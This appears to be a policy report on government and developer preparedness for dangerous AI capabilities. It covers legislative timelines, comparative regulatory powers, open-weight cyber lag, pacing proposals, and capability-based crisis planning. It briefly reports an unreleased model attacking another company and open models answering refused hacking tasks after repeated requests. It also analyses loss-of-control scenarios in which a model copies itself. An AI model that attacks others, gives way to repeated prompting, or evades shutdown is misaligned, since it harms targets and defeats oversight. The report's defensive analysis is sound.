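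Such a system depends on developers that want to stay on good terms with Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. Congress might find it hard to close this gap. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

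### How long laws take

Governments that wanted firmer authority have needed between four months and more than five years to get it.

| Law | First proposed | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
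| EU AI Act: formal entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU AI Act: duties for developers of general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act: power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |

Even California's 12 months would be long compared with the pace of AI. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year.

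California's figure also leaves out the time spent on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its failure taught him what the governor would accept. Counting from that bill's introduction, the state took 23 months. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 but enacted fewer than 150, or about one in eight, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

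The Chinese measures were quick because government agencies issued them without going through the legislature. An American agency can sometimes move as fast, but only if Congress has already given it the power, and Congress has mostly not done so for AI models.

### What each system provides

| System | Information | Power to stop a model | Expert staff | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary early access | Export controls, on an untested legal basis | NSA and CAISSI | Several officials, by unpublished rules |
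| European Union | Compulsory reports and tests | Yes, since August 2026 | AI Office and outside scientists | European Commission |
| California and New York | Compulsory reports | No, only fines | No large testing team | State officials, after a violation |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary early access | No power written for AI | AISI | Ministers, with no set procedure |
| China | Filing and assessment before public launch | Yes | State laboratories and institutes | Cyberspace regulator |

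#### The European Union

The EU has the most complete legal authority of the democracies compared here. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

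A code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models should assess severe risks, protect model weights and report serious incidents. Signing is optional, but a company that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The Commission's powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how quickly it would use them. They also apply mainly to models on the European market. The OpenAI model that attacked another company in July had not been released, and the AI Act gives the Commission much less power over unreleased models.

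#### California and New York

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. They must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Britain and the federal government get this information only if a company offers it.

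The state can use this information to punish a violation, with fines of up to $1 million, but not to block a release. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and make other changes that brought the act closer to California's law. When the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

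#### The United Kingdom

Britain's AISI may be the most capable government testing body in the world, but it has no legal right to see a model and can't stop a release. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. When the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to hold back new models until it had finished its own tests, Britain had no legal power to make them wait.

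The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers general emergency powers to issue temporary regulations when something threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The regulations expire after 30 days at most, and within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. No government has used these powers, but the time limits show that a law can allow quick action and still require ministers to defend it soon afterwards.

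#### China

China regulates particular uses of AI rather than covering them all in a single law. Its rules cover generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content and, since 2026, chatbots that imitate human relationships, among other uses. Companies must file many public-facing models with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before launch, and the regulator can order a service to stop.

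In February 2025, the government also added AI to its national emergency plan, which covers disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. The plan sorts emergencies by severity and assigns responsibility for each level to national or local authorities. Officials would therefore already have a chain of command for an AI emergency, which the US government lacked in April 2026.

It is harder to judge whether they would get the right information. The assessments before launch mostly cover what a chatbot says, including politically forbidden content, so a model that is good at hacking can still pass. The speed also comes with less accountability, since companies have little chance of overturning a regulator's decision in court.

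### Where readiness is weakest

The most systematic comparison of governments is World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses 24 countries on the evidence available at the end of August. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at Chinese institutions did most of the writing. They compared the countries in six areas:

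- laws, public bodies and the resources to run them;
- research on AI safety and the testing of models;
- checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments;
- spotting risks and dealing with incidents;
- responsibility for harm, including harm that involves open models, AI agents or suppliers;
- cooperation with other countries, training and public information.

The researchers divided these areas into 22 indicators and asked 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They rated each country on every indicator, using tiers from S (the highest) to D. To reach a tier, a country must meet set conditions, and extra points elsewhere can't make up for an unmet condition. They treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They do not add up the results or rank countries.

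| Arrangement | Share of countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and recovering | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |
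| Controlling how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

Countries did best on laws and public bodies, and worst on safety testing, checks on developers and responsibility for harm. Most governments have written a strategy and named an authority, but far fewer can quickly detect a problem or make a company change what it is doing. High-income countries were better prepared overall, while the other income groups scored about the same as one another.

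The tiers are an imperfect measure of readiness for a dangerous capability. To reach tier A for controlling deployment, a country must have suspended or restricted an AI product since 2024, so a government with an excellent procedure but no reason to use it can't score above B. But action by a data-protection authority counts, so Italy's decision to block the chatbot DeepSeek over privacy in January 2025 would help it meet the condition. The June 12 order would presumably help the United States too, because the government doesn't need to have published its reasons.

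A "no" also means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so secretive governments could look less prepared than they are. But the basic pattern is believable because it matches what happened in the richest country in the sample, where the government could name a decision-maker within weeks but had no settled way to control a release.

### Whether Washington is losing its experts

A government can use outside information and an old law, but it needs people of its own who understand the evidence. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective effort on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, and that this work must start now.

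The clearest loss was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The June executive order then gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives to federal agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main civilian testing body, had a small budget and no permanent leader.

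The order also required the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. Filling the jobs will take longer, because federal hiring has averaged about 100 days in recent years and a top-secret clearance can take another eight months. If the clearance process begins only after the hiring process ends, a specialist recruited in August 2026 to work on the classified cyber test would start in summer 2027.

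The NSA still has some of the world's best hackers, and CAISSI, then called CAISI, managed to test Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the few weeks of the suspension. Money can also help a government build a team faster. Britain gave AISI's forerunner £100 million in the spring of 2023 and had researchers working there before the end of the year. But people with these skills can earn far more at an AI company, so a government may lose a team in less time than it took to build.

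Borrowing experts from developers helps in an emergency but creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, has offered to place technical staff alongside government testers, and although these staff know the model best, their employer wants it approved.

### The case against legislating early

Legislation is slow, which is a reason to start before a crisis, but some critics think the laws would be worse than the gap they are meant to close. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in 2026 that developers could, without a new law, share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. It also argued that a legal choke point would eventually become a political tool, whatever its designers intended.

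The events of June partly support this argument, because they show that an administration may use power over AI models in ways that look political. But the administration did so without any new law. The lack of a statute therefore did not protect Anthropic, and it left the company without the published criteria and right of appeal that a statute could have included.

Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add an entire chapter while they were negotiating the rest. But having a bill already in progress gave the EU a head start, and the new duties applied less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The EU left many of the details to the code of practice, which took less than a year to write and is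 easier to revise than the act.

Critics also warn that regulation favours large companies. If reporting cost $2 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on reporting, while one with $20 million would spend 10%. California avoids most of this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Informal rules can also favour large companies, which are more likely to have someone in Washington who can learn the details. When the White House explained its framework in August, companies it had not invited were left without the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

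Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the restriction and a court can review it. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order already contains the framework for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory.

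An expiry date and definitions that experts can update would make a short law of this kind easier to correct. The danger of political abuse would remain, but an administration that wanted to punish a company would have to publicly give reasons and defend them before a judge, neither of which it had to do in June.

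## Gaining time through restricted access and slower development

When developers and governments can't finish a protection any sooner, they can still narrow the preparedness gap by delaying the danger. They can keep a finished model away from people who might misuse it, or slow the research and training that lead to a dangerous capability. A developer can restrict access on its own within a day, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. Slower development also reduces dangers inside the company, such as theft of the weights, but a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without delaying anyone else.

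### Adaptation buffers

Restricted access rarely lasts, because other developers eventually build similar models and some of them publish the weights. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

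Toner argues that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't permanently keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands.

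Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

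Toner supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, and evaluators can get better at forecasting which abilities will come next. Defenders could use the time to train critical infrastructure operators, build defensive tools with the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for this kind of work to complement limits on what models can do.

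Defenders often have less time than the full buffer, because a thief or a customer who gets past the safeguards may have the capability before it is widely available. Toner also warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would end the buffer without a new release. She doubts that adaptation would help much if the danger came from AI systems escaping human control.

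### How far open-weight models lag

For cyberattacks, the buffer depends largely on how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this by comparing both kinds of model on the same tests. It matches an open model to the closed model with the most similar results, then counts the months between their release dates.

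The first test has 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. The second test uses simulated networks, including The Last Ones, on which each model gets ten runs.

| Open-weight model | Match on short tasks | Match on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
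| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the leading open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The figure for simulated networks is less certain because AISI has only a few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results cover only hacking. The lag in general ability has grown from three months in October 2025 to four, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026) in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The lag may be narrowing only in hacking, or the narrowing may partly reflect which few models AISI compared.

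A more serious limitation is that the lag describes only past releases. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models that came out before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it does not know how long open developers will take to reproduce those jumps. If the lag stayed the same, they would do so between August and November. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in mid-July, did better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary British and American government tests but much worse than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

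Once open models catch up, little prevents attackers from using them. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but answered when the request was repeated a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. The open models are also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

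Suppose a software supplier uses a new closed model to find a serious design flaw in its product, and replacing the faulty part at every customer will take 9 months. If an open-weight model can find and exploit the same flaw after 5 months, the buffer is 5 months and customers would be exposed for 4. With an 8-month buffer, the middle of the 2025 range, they would be exposed for only 1 month. If the supplier gets access to the closed model two months late, it loses two months of the buffer.

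### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, but it can weaken the model first. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. It released the model on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

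The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It also raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent, but this may make little difference to an attacker who can try again or choose another target. A model that is good at general programming can probably work out much of what it was never taught about hacking. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, although this takes more effort than repeating a refused request.

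The result is a modest gain in safety and probably a very short delay. Even so, Moonshot was willing to give up some performance to limit misuse of a model it could never recall. Other open-weight developers could copy the method or take it further.

### Proposals to slow development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,324.

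The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to slow AI development and to decide later whether to use it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI at some point.

Unlike a pause, "pacing" as Leicht (2026) describes it in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* means choosing the speed of development, faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered more specific versions.

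#### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI-assisted AI research. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

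Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
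|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the first two assume that companies apply the wait to every later model. The comparison between measures is more useful than the exact figures. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But he was measuring how far it could set Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland was measuring the delay to dangerous capabilities. That delay is much shorter because research continues during the six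 weeks and the postponed run can use whatever the researchers discover.

#### Limits based on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if people can't understand it (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Partly for that reason, Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the idea as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

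Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. If the limit worked, there would be no preparedness gap for the protections covered by that milestone, because developers would need to have them in place before going below the limit.

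In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. A limit on loss would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

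For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the difference was due to reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behaved the same way, a capability that would otherwise arrive in 12 months would take about 23 months under the limit, with a range of 16 to 34 months. The true delay would probably be shorter, because developers would shift their effort to whatever the limit did not cover.

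#### The case for a full halt

Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. He expects learning to make superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States can't gain enough time alone.

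The mathematician Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely with the right choices, and that stopping would give up great benefits and let authoritarian states build it first. Leicht objects that the world could halt progress and then have to resume it from a worse position.

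How much time is enough depends on the danger. Two extra months could let a hospital finish repairing its software. But some people think controlling a superintelligence is an unsolved scientific problem, and on that view two months would do little to help. The case for a halt depends mainly on the danger of a superintelligence that no one can control.

### If rivals do not slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies that want to slow down may not. Each may prefer that all of them slow down, but has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. If a company with a lead of a few months waited 60–90 days and its competitors did not, it would lose much of that lead.

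A slowdown by the leaders alone can make defenders worse off. Suppose a closed model would gain a dangerous capability in month 12 and an open-weight model in month 17, and attackers get the capability only from the open model. The repair takes 9 months, as in the earlier example, and a slowdown lasts 3 months.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap if repair starts when the closed model appears | Gap if repair starts in month 10 |
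|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 17 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Only closed developers slow down | Month 15 | Month 17 | 7 months | 2 months |
| Everyone slows down | Month 15 | Month 20 | 4 months | None |

If defenders wait to prepare until the closed model has the capability, a slowdown by its developers leaves them three months less to prepare, because the warning comes later but attackers get the capability when they would have anyway. A slowdown by all developers doesn't give these defenders more time, since it delays the warning and the danger equally. It closes the gap only if defenders start preparing based on a forecast, before any model has the capability.

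If the attacker steals the closed model's weights, however, a slowdown by its developer would delay the attacker too. It may also delay open developers if they depend on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Willison reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Amodei also wants to keep tight export controls on chips, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That lead could plausibly cover a single wait of two or three months, but it is less likely to cover the years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

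### Checking that companies comply

Every proposal needs a way to catch cheating. Because perplexity is a number, a limit on it is easier to check than a general promise to be safe, but companies could manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. They still think a limit would be better than none. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

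A waiting period would require someone to know what employees use a new model for. Amodei wants developers to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check this directly. But it may be hard to separate ordinary programming from work on the model's successor, since a model that speeds up ordinary programming also gives researchers more time for that work.

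*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how much they use for research on new capabilities, safety research and customers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but auditors would still have to decide whether an ambiguous experiment counts as safety research. An American auditor would also have no access to Chinese data centres unless the two countries agreed to it.

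### Who sets the pace, and who benefits

A company with a lead could benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the leading company set the pace for the race. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors.

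Amodei's support for export controls and a crackdown on distillation fits the charge of regulatory capture, because both would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals, but other parts of his plan do not fit. The waiting period would apply to whichever company had just trained a much stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that following the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking a favourable regulator would normally want protection from both stricter state laws and lawsuits. The risk of capture would also depend on who ran the agency that set the length of the wait.

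Restricted access concentrates power more directly than slower development does, because a developer or government chooses who may use the strongest tools. A hospital without access must wait while better-connected organisations use the tools to find flaws in their own systems. Limits on research need not have this effect. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. People would get more use out of existing models, but later models would arrive more slowly.

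That delay also has a downside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a few months' delay would mean deaths that could have been prevented, and a halt of many years would mean far more. The proposals that slow only research would at least let doctors and scientists keep using existing models.

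### Using the time gained

Anthropic said that postponing its training run let it move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). That figure does not show how serious the issues were or whether Anthropic could have fixed them without the delay. But the company clearly had uses for a few extra weeks, and Amodei said it would postpone training further if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

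It is harder for people outside the company to use the time. Anthropic disclosed the postponement on November 30, at the end of the month in which training had been due to start. A hospital or software supplier could have planned around an earlier announcement, especially one describing the abilities Anthropic expected the next model to have. Without that information, outsiders would not know which repairs to start.

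## What preparation looks like in practice

Hospitals, software suppliers and governments can prepare without knowing what the next AI model will be able to do, because very different emergencies require some of the same actions. Whether the cause is a cyberattack, a new virus or a model that nobody can switch off, somebody has to notice the problem, take charge and keep essential services running. These actions, which a government must be able to carry out in a crisis, are called response functions.

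Governments more often begin by ranking possible disasters by likelihood and damage, then prepare for the ones at the top. This works well if the ranking is right and the disaster takes roughly the expected form, but it worked badly for Britain in 2020.

### Why Britain's influenza plans failed

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) presents the first findings of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19. From 2005 until the pandemic began, officials rated influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, with 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case".

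Hallett agrees that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, and says it still is. The officials' mistake was to let it stand for every other pandemic. Their 2019 risk assessment contained only two scenarios for infectious disease:

| Scenario | Assumed deaths | Assumed non-fatal casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| New infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

The assessment's second scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never became a pandemic. The assessment did not cover a new disease that could spread as widely as influenza. Hallett considers such a disease foreseeable, because SARS and MERS were both recent coronavirus outbreaks.

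The choice of scenario also affected what Britain could do. Planners treated widespread illness and death as inevitable and concentrated on coping with them. They gave little thought to a system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly. The government had a single pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, and virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Testing and tracing would help against many diseases, so planners who had started from what a response would require, instead of from a scenario, might have noticed that Britain lacked such a system.

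Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Officials were meant to use the assessments to identify useful capabilities and then adapt them to events. She also said her office did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Her point about capacity is fair, but officials can't adapt a testing system that does not exist. Hallett wants planners to use several scenarios for each risk and to give less weight to likelihood.

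Likelihood is even harder to judge for AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, although a stolen model could cause an emergency within hours.

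### From scenarios to response functions

Mengesha and colleagues adapt a method called capability-based planning, which defence and disaster planners already use. It doesn't require anyone to decide which disaster is likeliest. (What they call a government capability is a response function in the terms used here.) The method has six steps:

1. Choose the broad classes of threat. Mengesha and colleagues use four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.
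2. Choose three yes-or-no questions for each class. For cyberattacks, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.
3. Write a scenario for every combination of answers, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 per class. If several scenarios fit a combination, use the most severe.
4. List the response functions, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".
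5. Rate every function in every scenario.
6. Apply a decision rule that turns the ratings into priorities.

The yes-or-no questions make it harder for planners to choose only the scenarios they already worry about. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of functions leaned towards it too.

Four classes should produce 32 scenarios, though Mengesha and colleagues give totals of 28 and 29 in different places. A planner who rated all 65 functions against 28 scenarios would have to rate 1,820 combinations.

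For each combination of scenario and function, raters first answer three questions. Does the scenario create a need for this function? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute? They then score the function's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score, where 1 is a national emergency, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 a threat to humanity's existence.

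A function's score can depend on when the government uses it. For example, an order to shut down a model is much more useful before the model has copied itself than afterwards. Raters assume that the government uses the function as soon as it would know that it should and be able to.

#### One row of the matrix

Suppose the function is ordering data centres to shut down a model, and the threat is loss of control. The three questions for this class of threat are whether the model is concentrated in a few places, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. All the ratings in this table are invented.

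| Scenario | Needed | Can improvise | No substitute | Effect | Side effects | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Few places, tangible harm, self-improving | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B. Few places, tangible harm, not self-improving | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Few places, intangible harm, self-improving | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D. Few places, intangible harm, not self-improving | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
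| E. Many places, tangible harm, self-improving | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| F. Many places, tangible harm, not self-improving | Yes | No | No | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| G. Many places, intangible harm, self-improving | Yes | No | No | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| H. Many places, intangible harm, not self-improving | No | – | – | – | – | 1 |

Mengesha and colleagues compare five decision rules, each of which counts the scenarios where a function meets certain conditions. Applied to this row, they give:

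| Rule | Conditions | Scenarios that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Needed, effect at least 2, side effects at most 2 | A, B, C, D | 50% |
| Decisive only | Effect 3, side effects at most 2 | A, B | 25% |
| Do no harm | Effect at least 2, side effects 1 | B, D | 25% |
| No substitute | No substitute, effect at least 2 | A, B, C, E | 50% |
| Worst-case insurance | No substitute, effect at least 2, severity 3 | A, C, E | 38% |

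In Scenario E, the result depends on the choice of rule. Shutting down data centres in many places could cut off hospitals and banks that rent computers there, so the function fails the no-regret rule. It passes the worst-case rule because nothing else would work and the alternative could be far worse. A government that mainly wants to avoid doing harm would rank the function differently from one that mainly fears extinction, even if they agreed on every rating.

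The "can improvise" column shows where preparation is necessary. The government could improvise the order in only two of the seven scenarios that require it, so it would have to prepare for the other five. To set priorities, it would calculate the same shares for every other function and compare them.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 functions. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If a full study found the same, a government could start on these functions before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept.

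The exception was the rule that counts only decisive functions. Mobilising institutions met it in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination seems to help in most crises but is decisive far less often than containment, which matters in fewer.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In the hardest, 12 of the 13 functions had no substitute, so a government missing any of those 12 might fail. Being fairly good at all of them may not be enough. If a government has a 90 percent chance of performing each one, and the chances are independent, it has only a 28 percent chance of performing all 12. At 99 percent for each function, the chance rises to 89 percent.

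Governments would also struggle to improvise these functions. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could do without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where health and security agencies already do some of the work.

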